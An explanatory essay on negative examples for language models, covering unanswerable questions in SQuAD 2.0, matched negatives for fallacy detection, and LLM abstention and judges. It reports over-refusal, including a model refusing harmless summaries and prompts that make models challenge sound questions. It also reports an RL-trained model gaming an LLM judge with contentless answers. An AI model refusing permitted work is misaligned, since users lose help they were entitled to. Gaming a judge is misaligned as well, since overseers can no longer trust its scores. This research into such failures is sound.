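The obvious way to make noise in an image is to add a random number to each pixel, and larger numbers make the picture harder to recognise. Text has no such scale, and *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018) points out that it is unclear even how to measure the distance between two sentences. Replacing one word can turn "I love you" into "I the you", an example from *Make Text Unlearnable* (2023). Adding noise to word vectors doesn't solve the problem, because the real word nearest to the altered vector may mean something else, as *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (2023) notes. So a developer has to choose between random letters, random words, deletions and reorderings, each of which produces a different kind of nonsense.

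In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) observe that most edits to a sentence change its meaning, whereas faint noise does not change the content of an image. They compare "Tesla moved to the city of Chicago in 1880" with "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881", which are nearly identical as strings but describe different events.

Changing the meaning of a text doesn't reliably produce a negative example, because the edited text usually has some other meaning, and often some other label. It is easier to leave an input with no correct answer when it has two parts, such as a paragraph and a question. Suppose a paragraph about the broadcaster ABC answers the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" It probably doesn't answer "What NBC division handles foreign television distribution?", although that question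 is just as fluent.

Readers can often understand a sentence despite errors in it. Jia cites an experiment by Pruthi and colleagues in which a one-character typo, chosen by an attacker, cut BERT's accuracy on a sentiment dataset from 90.3% to 45.8%. People can usually read past such a typo, so it makes a poor negative example even when it causes the model to fail. With heavier damage, it is hard to say when a sentence becomes meaningless, since a patient expert can extract some meaning even from shuffled sentences. The annotators for *A Lightweight Method to Generate Unanswerable Questions in English* (2023) had instructions to ignore grammatical errors unless they obscured the meaning. Under that rule, "lunch drive what?" counts as unanswerable, but two annotators could easily disagree about a milder case.

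Readers also supply knowledge that the text lacks. Davis (2021), in *Unanswerable Questions about Images and Texts*, gives the example of a passage in which Union forces fight at the Battle of Olustee. The passage doesn't name the war, but many American readers could identify it at once. Fewer of them could identify the war that included the Battle of White Mountain, though Czech readers might do so easily. Whether an input deserves a label can therefore depend on who is reading.

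### One sentence in four tasks

Whether a text counts as a negative example also depends on the task. For example, sorting the words of the restaurant review "The food was not good and the service was awful" alphabetically gives "and awful food good not service the the was was".

A classifier that sorts reviews by topic should still file these words under restaurants. A sentiment classifier can reasonably predict "negative", since "awful" is a strong clue. Its confidence should be limited, because the same ten words also make "The food was good and the service was not awful", but equal probabilities would be too uncertain.

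In an inference task, suppose the premise is "Every dish tasted bad and the waiters were terrible". The original review follows from this premise, but the rearranged version that says the food was good contradicts it, so the scrambled words support neither answer. In a grammaticality task, where the labels are "acceptable" and "unacceptable", the scrambled review is an ordinary example whose correct label is "unacceptable". Training the model to be uncertain about it would teach it a mistake.

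Deleting only "not" from the sentence in its original order leaves "The food was good and the service was awful". The topic is unchanged and the sentence is acceptable English. As a hypothesis, it now contradicts the premise, so it still has a definite label in that task. But the review is now mixed, and neither "positive" nor "negative" clearly fits.

| Task | Words scrambled | "Not" deleted | "Not" deleted and words scrambled |
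|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | Restaurants | Restaurants | Restaurants |
| Sentiment (positive or negative) | Probably negative | No clear label | No clear label |
| Inference from the premise | No label | Contradiction | Contradiction, if the reader restores an order |
| Grammaticality | Unacceptable | Acceptable | Unacceptable |

The last column may be surprising. Without "not", the words fit two sensible reviews, one with good food and awful service and one with awful food and good service. Both reviews are mixed and contradict the premise, so a reader can still label the words without knowing which review was meant.

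For a sentiment classifier with two labels, deleting one word from the ten-word sentence makes a better negative example than scrambling all ten words, because the result is fluent and its evidence for the two labels is balanced. If the task had a third label for mixed reviews, the shortened sentence would be an ordinary training example. Gupta and colleagues define a destructive transformation relative to the task's labels, so no operation on text, such as sorting, is destructive in itself.

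A nonsensical input can look intact. Davis notes that a chess program accepts any arrangement of pieces on the board and returns a move, even when one side has two kings. Anyone can read such a position, but the rules of chess don't cover it, so there is no correct move.

### Unanswerable questions written by people

SQuAD 2.0 is the most ambitious attempt to meet the conditions by hand. In *Know What You Don't Know*, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) paid crowd workers to write 53,775 questions that the accompanying paragraph does not answer. The workers wrote up to five questions per paragraph and saw real SQuAD questions as examples.

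They also had to follow two rules. Each question had to refer to things in the paragraph, since otherwise a system could reject it for sharing too few words with the text. The paragraph also had to contain a plausible wrong answer of the right type. If a question asks which company was founded in 1992 and the paragraph mentions no company, a system can reject the question for that reason alone.

One paragraph about American conservation law mentions a 1937 treaty that restricted whaling, but doesn't name it, and then mentions the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. A worker asked, "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?" The question is fluent and relevant, and a careless reader might well answer with the name of the Act.

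Rajpurkar and colleagues tested three systems that could decline to answer, so the setup is closer to a reject class than to entropy regularisation. The best system scored 66.3 F1 on SQuAD 2.0, where always declining would have scored 48.9. The same design scored 85.8 on SQuAD 1.1, where every question has an answer. People scored 89.5 on SQuAD 2.0 and 91.2 on SQuAD 1.1, although the SQuAD 2.0 figure comes from a majority vote and the SQuAD 1.1 figure from single workers.

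The researchers then replaced the human-written questions with two kinds of automatic negatives. For one kind, they paired a real question with a different paragraph from the same article, chosen for the words it shared with the question. For the other, they used Jia and Liang's rules, which turn "ABC" into "NBC" and "domestic" into "foreign". They trained and tested each system on the same kind of negative. The table gives F1 scores on an even mix of answerable and unanswerable questions.

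| System | Question with another paragraph | Question changed by rule | Question written by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF-No-Answer | 76.6 | 84.8 | 62.6 |
| DocumentQA | 79.2 | 84.8 | 64.8 |
| DocumentQA with ELMo word vectors | 83.0 | 89.6 | 67.6 |

The questions changed by rule were the easiest, although they differ from real questions by only a few words, so resembling real input was not enough to make them hard. The systems probably learned to detect the swaps, for example by checking whether a name appears in the paragraph. The re-paired questions may look harder than they are, because some of the new paragraphs could contain the answer, and a system that finds it is marked wrong.

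Many of the human-written questions also rely on swaps. Of 100 that the researchers inspected, 21 changed a name, number or date and 20 used an antonym. The others used a wide range of tricks. For example, one question was which service a broadcaster gave away "unconditionally", but the paragraph describes a free service with conditions. The plausible answers were effective distractors, since about half of all wrong answers to unanswerable questions matched them exactly.

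Seven of the 100 questions did have an answer in the paragraph. This error rate is low for such a difficult writing task, but a model trained on these questions still learns to decline some it should answer.

### The cues that remained

By January 2021, several systems had passed the human score on SQuAD 2.0, according to *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (Asai and Choi, 2020). One system could tell answerable from unanswerable questions with 94.1% accuracy. A BERT classifier that saw only the question reached 63.0%, where guessing gives 50%. A question's wording therefore provides a little of the information needed to tell whether it is answerable, and comparing the question with the paragraph provides most of the rest.

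The comparison can be shallow. *Explainable Semantic Text Relations* (2025) cites Yatskar's finding that many of the questions are relatively easy because they contain false premises or "entity salad". In *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, Sen and Saffari (2020) found that questions sharing few words with the paragraph were easier to recognise as unanswerable, despite the rule about relevance. They also found that single words can be strong cues. In the training data, 85% of the questions containing "n't" and 89% of those containing "never" have no answer.

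A model that relies on this cue can appear to understand the question. When Sen and Saffari negated the test questions, changing "Who was the Norse leader" to "Who wasn't the Norse leader", a BERT model trained on SQuAD 2.0 repeated its original answer less than 3% of the time. Models trained on four other datasets repeated theirs 48% to 94% of the time. But the SQuAD 2.0 model may have just learned to decline any question that contains a negation. Tran and colleagues' negation attack supports this suspicion, because it made models decline questions they had answered correctly.

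Well-written negatives also did little to make the model reject nonsense. Sen and Saffari cut each question down to its first word, such as "Who". About half of the test questions are unanswerable even in full, so a model that always declined would have scored about 50. BERT scored 22.8, so it must have answered more than half of the unanswerable questions when given only their first word. With no question at all, it scored 49.5, so it probably declined almost every time.

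Real users also ask questions that a document can't answer, and these are harder to recognise. The table shows how accurately the systems in Asai and Choi predicted whether a question had an answer. Natural Questions consists of Google searches, and TyDi QA contains questions written by native speakers of 11 languages.

| Information available | SQuAD 2.0 | Natural Questions | TyDi QA |
|---|---|---|---|
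| None (most common label) | 50.0% | 58.9% | 58.2% |
| Question only | 63.0% | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| Question and text | 94.1% | 82.5% | 79.4% |

The question alone adds 12 to 14 percentage points on every dataset, so the unanswerable questions that crowd workers wrote on purpose are about as hard to identify from their wording as those that real users asked by chance. The text then adds 31 points on SQuAD 2.0 but only nine or ten on the others. Part of that gap may be unrelated to how people wrote the questions, because the systems differ and the natural datasets come with whole articles instead of one paragraph.

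But natural questions also have faults as negatives. Many items marked as unanswerable in *Natural Questions*, such as "all I want for christmas is you mariah carey tour", aren't questions. *Question Answering for Privacy Policies* (2019) counts 20 such items in a sample of 100. Others have an answer on another web page, or in the same article, where an annotator overlooked it.

### Tasks with a label for missing evidence

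Some tasks already have a label for inputs like these. An inference model can predict "neutral", and a fact-checking model trained on FEVER can predict "not enough information". The hypothesis "The restaurant was full" is neutral given the premise about bad dishes and terrible waiters. Rajpurkar and colleagues compare their task to this kind of judgement because both require judging whether a text supports a particular conclusion.

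Neutral pairs are built-in negatives in that they are fluent, often on topic, and support neither "entailment" nor "contradiction". But they are unsuitable for entropy regularisation because they have a correct label, "neutral", which the model should predict confidently. Equal probabilities across the three labels would put two thirds of the probability on wrong answers.

It is hard to decide what a model should output for damaged text. If a hypothesis has been reduced to the single word "restaurant", "neutral" is a sensible answer, but by Gupta and colleagues' reasoning about scrambled hypotheses, the input lies outside the task. These two views require opposite training targets, so the developer has to choose between them before making any negative examples.

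Labelling damaged text "not enough information" would be simple and would work much like a reject class, but the label would then cover both missing evidence and broken input. Davis argues that different failures call for different replies. If someone asks what colour the horse is in a photograph without a horse, the best reply is that there is no horse. If someone asks what the rug ate for lunch, a better reply is "What are you talking about?" Neither a single label nor a flat set of probabilities can distinguish between these failures.

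### Matching the reasoning

Davis describes a method for questions about images that suggests a more principled way to make negatives. Mahendru and colleagues extracted what a question assumes, such as that the ground is wet in "Why is the ground wet?", and then searched for a similar picture in which only that assumption was false. The question is unchanged, so its wording contains no cue. But the method works only because the researchers could say what makes such a question answerable.

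*Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection* (Singh, Pathak and Singh, 2026) applies a similar idea to arguments. A fallacy detector reads an argument and either names the fallacy in it or answers "none". The paper uses the philosopher Douglas Walton's argumentation schemes, which are common patterns of reasoning, each with its own critical questions. For example, an argument about the climate may cite a climatologist or a talk-show host. Both versions appeal to expert opinion, but the one citing the talk-show host fails the critical question of whether the person is a real expert.

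A matched negative is an argument that uses the same scheme as a fallacy, but correctly. Two annotators found only three matched negatives among 183 "none" examples from four benchmarks. The others included off-topic remarks, bare opinions and arguments built on other schemes. A detector could therefore do well on these benchmarks by recognising the scheme, without judging whether the argument was sound.

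To test this, Singh and colleagues had the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash write two sound arguments for each fallacious one, on the same topic and in a similar style. One, the matched negative, used the fallacy's scheme and answered its critical question, while the other, a control, used a different scheme. The model wrote both from scratch, since an edited fallacy would still contain words that could reveal its origin. A second language model filtered the results, and people later judged 67 of 72 matched negatives to be valid.

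A classifier trained on the CoCoLoFa benchmark wrongly flagged 16.6% of the benchmark's own "none" examples as fallacies, but 58.9% of the matched negatives. For a classifier trained on Reddit comments, the rates were 5.7% and 62.0%.

The CoCoLoFa classifier flagged the controls even more often, at 93.5%. This is still consistent with the idea that matching matters, because it labelled 85.9% of the controls with the fallacy that corresponds to the scheme they used, and only 0.4% with the original fallacy. It had learned to recognise schemes and treated each one as a fallacy. Some of the flags were also correct, because people judged only 77.5% of a sample of controls to be valid.

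The exact rates depend on how the arguments were generated, and Singh and colleagues warn against reading them as error rates for everyday use. Three large language models showed the same preference for the scheme, but false alarms increased less, from 24.1% to 37.6% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 32.5% to 33.0% for Qwen3.6-27B. When the prompt asked only whether the argument was fallacious, all three flagged the matched negatives less often than the benchmark's own examples. Evidence from human-written text is limited but consistent with the main result. The CoCoLoFa classifier flagged 7 of 13 naturally occurring matched arguments, compared with 19% of sound arguments on other schemes.

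Negatives chosen for their general resemblance to fallacies were less effective than matched negatives. The organisers of Touché, a 2026 competition, had selected sound arguments that look like fallacies, and the CoCoLoFa classifier flagged 26.2% of them as fallacious. On other text from Reddit, it flagged 42.9% of matched negatives and 16.3% of ordinary "none" examples. The comparison is rough because the arguments are different.

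Matched negatives make sense and have a correct label, "none", so they are not nonsensical inputs. But constructing either kind requires a theory of the task. Singh and colleagues write that a matched negative is undefined without a scheme and a critical question to target.

In film reviews, a developer's theory might be that sentiment is the writer's own judgement of the film. A matched negative would then use the vocabulary of judgement without judging the film, as in the plot summary "A brilliant surgeon makes a terrible mistake and loses a loving family". This sentence is fluent and could appear in a real review, and a classifier that relies on emotional words would probably label it confidently. If sentiment is instead the emotional tone of the text, the same sentence has negative sentiment.

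### How the constructions compare

None of the common constructions meets all four conditions. Human-written questions come closest, but they are expensive, and models learned to detect their cues once they had enough training examples. The ratings below describe typical cases, and any of them can change with the task and the model.

| Construction | Deserves no label | Resembles real input | Draws a confident answer | Has no superficial cue |
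|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input reduction | Partly, since some fragments carry valid patterns | No, usually far too short | Usually | No, length gives it away |
| Shuffled words | Depends on the task | Partly, with the right words in the wrong order | Usually, from classifiers of the BERT family | No, neighbouring words don't fit together |
| Random noise | Depends on the amount | Depends on the amount | Often | No, odd words or gaps give it away |
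| Unrelated text | Usually, unless the task's labels happen to fit | No, topic and style differ | Sometimes | No, topic and style give it away |
| Generated text | Uncertain until people check it | Yes, if the generator is good | Sometimes, though some generators aim for uncertainty | Partly, depending on the generator and prompt |
| Human-written questions | Usually (93 of 100 in SQuAD 2.0) | Yes | Often from systems of 2018, rarely from later ones | Partly, with negation and low word overlap as cues |

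## Does the idea carry over to large language models?

Entropy regularisation assumes that a model's probabilities refer to possible answers. If a film review classifier gives "positive" and "negative" 0.5 each, those probabilities express uncertainty about the sentiment. But a large language model writes its reply one token at a time, and its probabilities refer to the next token, so they can be spread out even when the model is certain of the answer. If a user asks for the capital of France, the model might be equally likely to start with "Paris", "The", "It" or "France", which gives an entropy of ln 4 ≈ 1.39, although all four openings lead to the same answer. Entropy can also be close to zero when the reply expresses complete doubt, for example if the model replies "I don't know" to an impossible question almost every time.

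Applying the entropy term to nonsensical prompts would train the wrong behaviour. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, entropy reaches its maximum of about 11.5 nats when every token is equally likely, so the model would answer nonsense with random tokens. Hendrycks and colleagues did flatten a language model's predictions on unfamiliar text, but they used the flattened predictions only to detect such text, so the quality of generated text didn't matter.

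Someone who asks a defective question needs a readable reply, and the right reply depends on the defect. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dog owner who has a prescription for 5 mg of a drug per kilogram and asks how much to give. The model should ask what the dog weighs. If a question rests on a false premise, the model should correct the premise, and if nobody knows the answer, it should decline to answer.

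### What the probabilities still reveal

In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) tested whether next-token probabilities can identify questions that a model should not answer. Five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters answered questions from SelfAware, a benchmark that mixes answerable and unanswerable ones. Wagner then trained a small classifier on the average log-probability of the answer's tokens and the entropy of the first token. For answerable questions, the classifier predicted with an AUROC of 64% to 84% whether the model's answer was correct. It did much worse at predicting whether a question was answerable.

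The table compares this signal with three others. The second test set, CREPE, contains real questions from a Reddit forum, some of which rest on a false premise.

| Source of the signal | Unanswerable questions (SelfAware) | False premises (CREPE) |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 54–67% | 50–58% |
| The model's own estimate of whether it can answer | 61–88% | 54–66% |
| The words of the question, without any language model | 87% | 59% |
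| The model's internal activations | 97–99% | 69–73% |

On SelfAware, the internal activations separate answerable from unanswerable questions almost perfectly, but a classifier that only counts words comes close, because the two kinds of question concern different subjects. CREPE is a fairer test. On it, the activations contain a moderate signal and the token probabilities contain almost none, so the models answer questions with false premises about as fluently as sound ones. However, when Wagner asked one model about invented countries, the token probabilities separated these questions from questions about real countries with an AUROC of 90%, probably because the model was less confident about unfamiliar names.

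*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) describes a similar gap in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Their internal states distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones, but the models still fail to decline the unsolvable ones.

### Training a model to abstain

Since the useful information is partly there and the model fails to put it into words, developers can train the words directly. Lin, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing RLHF for Robust Unanswerability Recognition and Trustworthy Response Generation in LLMs*, describe one design. Each negative example pairs a question with passages that do not contain the answer, and its target is a fixed reply saying so. The loss combines these examples with ordinary ones:

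loss = −α × log p(correct answer | question, passage with the answer) − β × log p(fixed reply | question, passages without it)

The weights α and β balance the two tasks. The fixed reply is in effect a reject class written as a sentence. In a second stage, a separate reward model scores the replies, penalising invented answers to unanswerable questions and rewarding abstention. The language model is trained to raise this score.

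Lin and colleagues report better results than a language model with a separate classifier, but only on their own dataset of Chinese questions. Their design is also limited by its fixed reply, which cannot include a question about the dog's weight or a correction of a false premise. If the passages in the negative examples are off topic, a model can also identify those examples by their low word overlap, as happened in SQuAD 2.0.

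### The entropy bonus in reinforcement learning

Entropy regularisation does have a place in the training of language models, but for a different purpose. In reinforcement learning, a model tries out answers and training raises the probability of those that earn a reward. If the model settles on one approach too early, it stops finding better ones. Developers can counter this with a bonus for entropy, so that training maximises

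average reward + α × average entropy of the next-token probabilities

The bonus applies to sensible problems and is meant to keep the model exploring. It does not train the model to recognise which questions it should answer.

The value of entropy regularisation is doubtful even for exploration. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) notes that models have performed well both with and without it. According to *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025), it brings little gain because very few of the huge number of possible responses are good. The paper proposes calculating entropy over a smaller set of tokens and adjusting α automatically.

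*TRE* (2026) adds that the bonus flattens the probabilities of all tokens, even though a single error can ruin a long chain of reasoning. If the bonus gives each token a 1% chance of being a fatal mistake, a chain of 32 tokens has a 72% chance of containing none, and a chain of 512 tokens has only a 0.6% chance. In the paper's experiments, a very weak bonus helped at a horizon of 32 tokens but not at 512.

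### How models treat defective questions

In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) removed the main referent from 142 factual questions, so that a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" They gave both versions to five open-weight models, which asked for clarification or declined to answer on 33.7% of the incomplete questions and answered the rest. The models' error rate on the questions they answered rose from 39.1% to 52.0%.

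The models' wording gave users little warning that a question was incomplete. Only 27.3% of the wrong answers to incomplete questions contained a hedge such as "I think", compared with 22.3% of the wrong answers to complete ones. The models stated an assumption or mentioned the missing information in just 5.7% of their answers to incomplete questions. Some of the shortened questions still narrowed the answer down considerably, so not every attempt to answer was a mistake.

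False premises produce larger differences between models. Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, audited the small on-device language model that Apple offers app developers. It invented answers to 69.1% of 110 questions with a false premise, while three other models of similar size did so for 7.3% to 26.4%. Apple's model refused only 0.7% of 150 valid questions, so general caution could not explain its few correct refusals. The other models ran on remote servers, which may explain some of the difference, but hardly a gap of more than 40 points.

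The Apple model's stated confidence was also about 99%, almost regardless of whether its answer was right. Comparing whole answers worked better. Pandey and colleagues drew several answers to the same question and had the model abstain when the answers disagreed, which reduced confidently invented answers from 75% to 3%. This method measures uncertainty about the answer rather than the next word, but it takes several times as much computation and leaves more questions unanswered.

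Language models are more likely to accept an unsupported premise when they can use it to answer the question. Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, added unsupported premises to school mathematics problems. One problem gave no prices. When the added premise was that Jones was born in Ohio, the model replied that it could not determine the total in dollars. When the premise was that Jones sold each item for $3, it calculated $42 without comment. Across four models, the share of problems flagged as unanswerable fell by 8 to 30 percentage points when the premise was usable.

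Madiraju concedes that $42 is a reasonable answer if the user is entitled to set the price. The behaviour is more worrying when the premise comes from a search result or another program. It also suggests a gap in the usual training data, because SQuAD 2.0 and similar datasets mostly train a model to detect missing information, and no information is missing when a false premise supplies the number.

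### Newer and larger models

Kirichenko and colleagues assembled 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer directly, including subjective and outdated ones. They tested 20 models, among them GPT-4o and versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 to 405 billion parameters. Size had almost no effect on how often the Llama models abstained when they should have.

Training for reasoning made the models worse at abstaining. The two reasoning models abstained 24% less often on average than the models they came from, even on mathematics and science. They often expressed uncertainty in their intermediate steps but then gave a definite answer. Raising one model's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens improved its accuracy but left abstention unchanged or made it worse.

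These models are now old, and some later ones do far better. Arena, a site that ranks language models, describes BullshitBench v2, a set of 100 questions by Peter Gostev that use real technical terms in a meaningless way. Three language models judged whether each reply clearly rejected the question. Rejection rates ranged from 2% to 91%, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 the highest, and the best models from OpenAI and Google reached 48%. Newer generations improved greatly on GPT-4o, which scored 12%, and Claude Opus 4.1, which scored 43%. Larger models also tended to do better, but more reasoning did not reliably help, and it lowered the rate for several model families.

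The ranking warrants some caution because Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also one of the three judges. Arena also mentions no valid questions among the 100, so a model that rejected every question would get a perfect score. An independent critique, also titled *BullshitBench v2*, argues that the score mixes the ability to detect nonsense with a style of refusing to engage. A model that noticed the problem but tried to be helpful would lose marks.

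Other recent tests show that strong models still have this problem. In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) asked 23 models about more than 60,000 terms and entities that do not exist. Average rates of invented answers reached 86.7% in some cases, and even frontier models often failed to abstain, especially when the question presumed that the thing existed. *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs* (2026) used medical exam questions with no correct option. The models could abstain, but on average they chose a wrong option about 70% of the time.

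Claude Opus 4.7 was most prone to this error after a prompt that urged caution, although Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked first on nonsense questions. The comparison is loose because these are different models, but it fits the earlier finding that learning to reject one kind of defect does not guarantee that a model will reject another.

### Does grading reward guessing?

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models answer everything partly because of how developers test them. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average and abstaining earns zero, so a model maximises its expected score by always guessing. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit. Developers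 who optimise for such scores will select models that guess.

They propose stating a confidence target t in the instructions. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model is right with probability p, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Multiplying by 1 − t turns this into p − t, so answering raises the expected score only when p is greater than t. With a target of 0.9, a mistake loses 9 points. Answering would then lower the expected score by one point at 80% confidence and raise it by half a point at 95%.

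The most direct support comes from Kirichenko and colleagues, who compared successive training stages of one family of models, Tülu 3. Imitating good replies and training on human preferences improved abstention on most kinds of question, but the last stage, which rewarded only verifiably correct results, reduced it. The results of Sadi and colleagues also fit, since their models mostly guessed and seldom labelled their answers as guesses, but their experiment does not test the cause. The two human raters in that study had marked many requests for clarification as incorrect answers, so the researchers had to relabel 247 replies, nearly all to incomplete questions, as abstentions.

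But benchmark incentives cannot be the whole explanation. The improvement from Claude Opus 4.1 to Sonnet 4.6 suggests that a developer can train a model to challenge bad questions even while most public tests still reward guessing.

Wagner's results point to a further difficulty with confidence targets, which reflect how likely the model is to be right. A model may give a fluent, high-probability answer to a question that has no right answer. Wagner set separate limits on two errors. A policy could answer at most 15% of unanswerable questions and give at most half of the wrong answers the model would otherwise have given. For an 8-billion-parameter model, a single threshold on confidence met both limits but let through only 31% of the correct answers. Adding a second threshold on the internal signal of answerability let through 75%. These percentages are rough because the test contained only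 16 correct answers.

This does not refute the proposal, because confidence targets reward the decision to answer or abstain, and a model trained on them could learn to use its internal signal. But Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the categories right, wrong and "I don't know" are incomplete. If a user asks about phones but means landlines, the best reply may be a clarifying question, yet their scoring rule would give it no more credit than "I don't know".

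### Judges and reward models

Developers still use some language models as classifiers, for example as reward models or as automatic judges that mark an answer right or wrong. The earlier methods fit these uses more closely because the model is again choosing between labels.

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* began with a failed training run. The model had stopped solving problems and wrote only short openings with no content, because its LLM judge kept marking them correct. The researchers then gave a range of judges answers with no content, along with the questions and the correct reference answers. On one set of general questions, two large open models marked these answers correct 51% and 66% of the time on average.

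The researchers trained a more reliable judge with negative examples. They started with 160,000 answers labelled "yes" or "no" and randomly sampled 20,000 of them. For each question in the sample, they had a language model write a new worked solution and kept only its first sentence, which usually just announces what the solution will do. They labelled these fragments "no", added them to the original data, and fine-tuned models with 7 and 32 billion parameters using ordinary cross-entropy.

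The new judges accepted almost none of the contentless answers on five benchmarks, although none of the test answers had appeared in the training data. The smaller judge also agreed closely with people on normal answers, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.90 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). An earlier judge was trained from the same 7-billion-parameter model on the same 160,000 examples, without the fragments as negative examples. It rejected nearly all contentless answers on one benchmark but accepted up to 11.5% on another, so the original data accounts for part of the new judges' ability to reject such answers and the negative examples account for the rest.

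The target here is a confident "no", which is the correct label for a contentless answer. A judge that gave "yes" and "no" equal probability would still let about half of such answers pass. The method is therefore closer to a reject class than to entropy regularisation. For reward models, Abbas and colleagues instead used synthetic outliers to train a detector for subjects on which the scores are unreliable.

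Judges can also miss subtler gaps. Madiraju deleted a necessary step from worked solutions, and four judges still accepted 78% to 99% of them. The judges were asked only whether the answer followed, so accepting a solution is defensible when the missing step is easy to infer. Nobody has shown that training on first sentences would help with this kind of omission.

### Wrong answers that look right

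The quality of negatives also matters when the question is sound and only the answer is wrong. In *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, Di, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write convincing but incorrect solutions to mathematics problems. Its reward was highest when the final answer was wrong, the format was correct and the reasoning looked good. In one example, a separate reward model gave 3.34 points to the convincing wrong solution, 3.21 to a correct one and −3.13 to an ordinary wrong one.

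Di and colleagues then showed other models pairs of solutions, one correct and one convincingly wrong, and trained them to prefer the correct one. For a model already trained with reinforcement learning, this raised the average score on seven benchmarks, mostly in mathematics, by 2.03%. Of the methods they compared for using negative solutions, only this one beat reinforcement learning alone on all three models.

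The result resembles the finding from image classification that negatives close to the real data are more useful for training than distant ones. But the negatives here are wrong answers rather than nonsensical inputs, so the model learns which solution to prefer, not how to recognise a question that makes no sense.

### The cost of refusing valid requests

A model that refuses too often also fails its users. The Apple model that invented answers to most false-premise questions refused to summarise 18.4% of 310 harmless texts, while its three competitors refused none. A model can therefore be not cautious enough in one task and too cautious in another, and making it more cautious overall would fix the first problem but worsen the second.

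Prompts that ask for more caution have had mixed effects. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a system prompt describing when to abstain helped without causing many unnecessary abstentions. In the medical tests without a correct option, a safety prompt lowered the share of invalid choices from about 70% to 48%, and most models lost little accuracy on valid questions, though some became overcautious. When Madiraju required a small model to first decide whether to answer, ask or reject, its accuracy on valid questions fell from 60.8% to 39.2%, and it identified contradictory questions less often.

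Wagner's experiment shows that such a prompt can make models object more often without improving their judgement. An 8-billion-parameter model received 120 CREPE questions with a false premise and 120 without one. With a normal prompt, it never explicitly challenged a false premise. When told to point out false assumptions, it challenged 74% of the false premises but also 57% of the sound questions. A second model challenged 76% and 78% respectively, so it could not tell the two apart.

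Wagner then used the internal signal to decide which questions should get the challenging prompt. The first model now challenged 42% of false premises and 14% of sound questions. About a quarter of CREPE questions have a false premise, so the model would make 105 justified challenges and 105 unjustified ones per 1,000 questions. If only 5% of users' questions had a false premise, it would make 21 justified challenges and 133 unjustified ones per 1,000.
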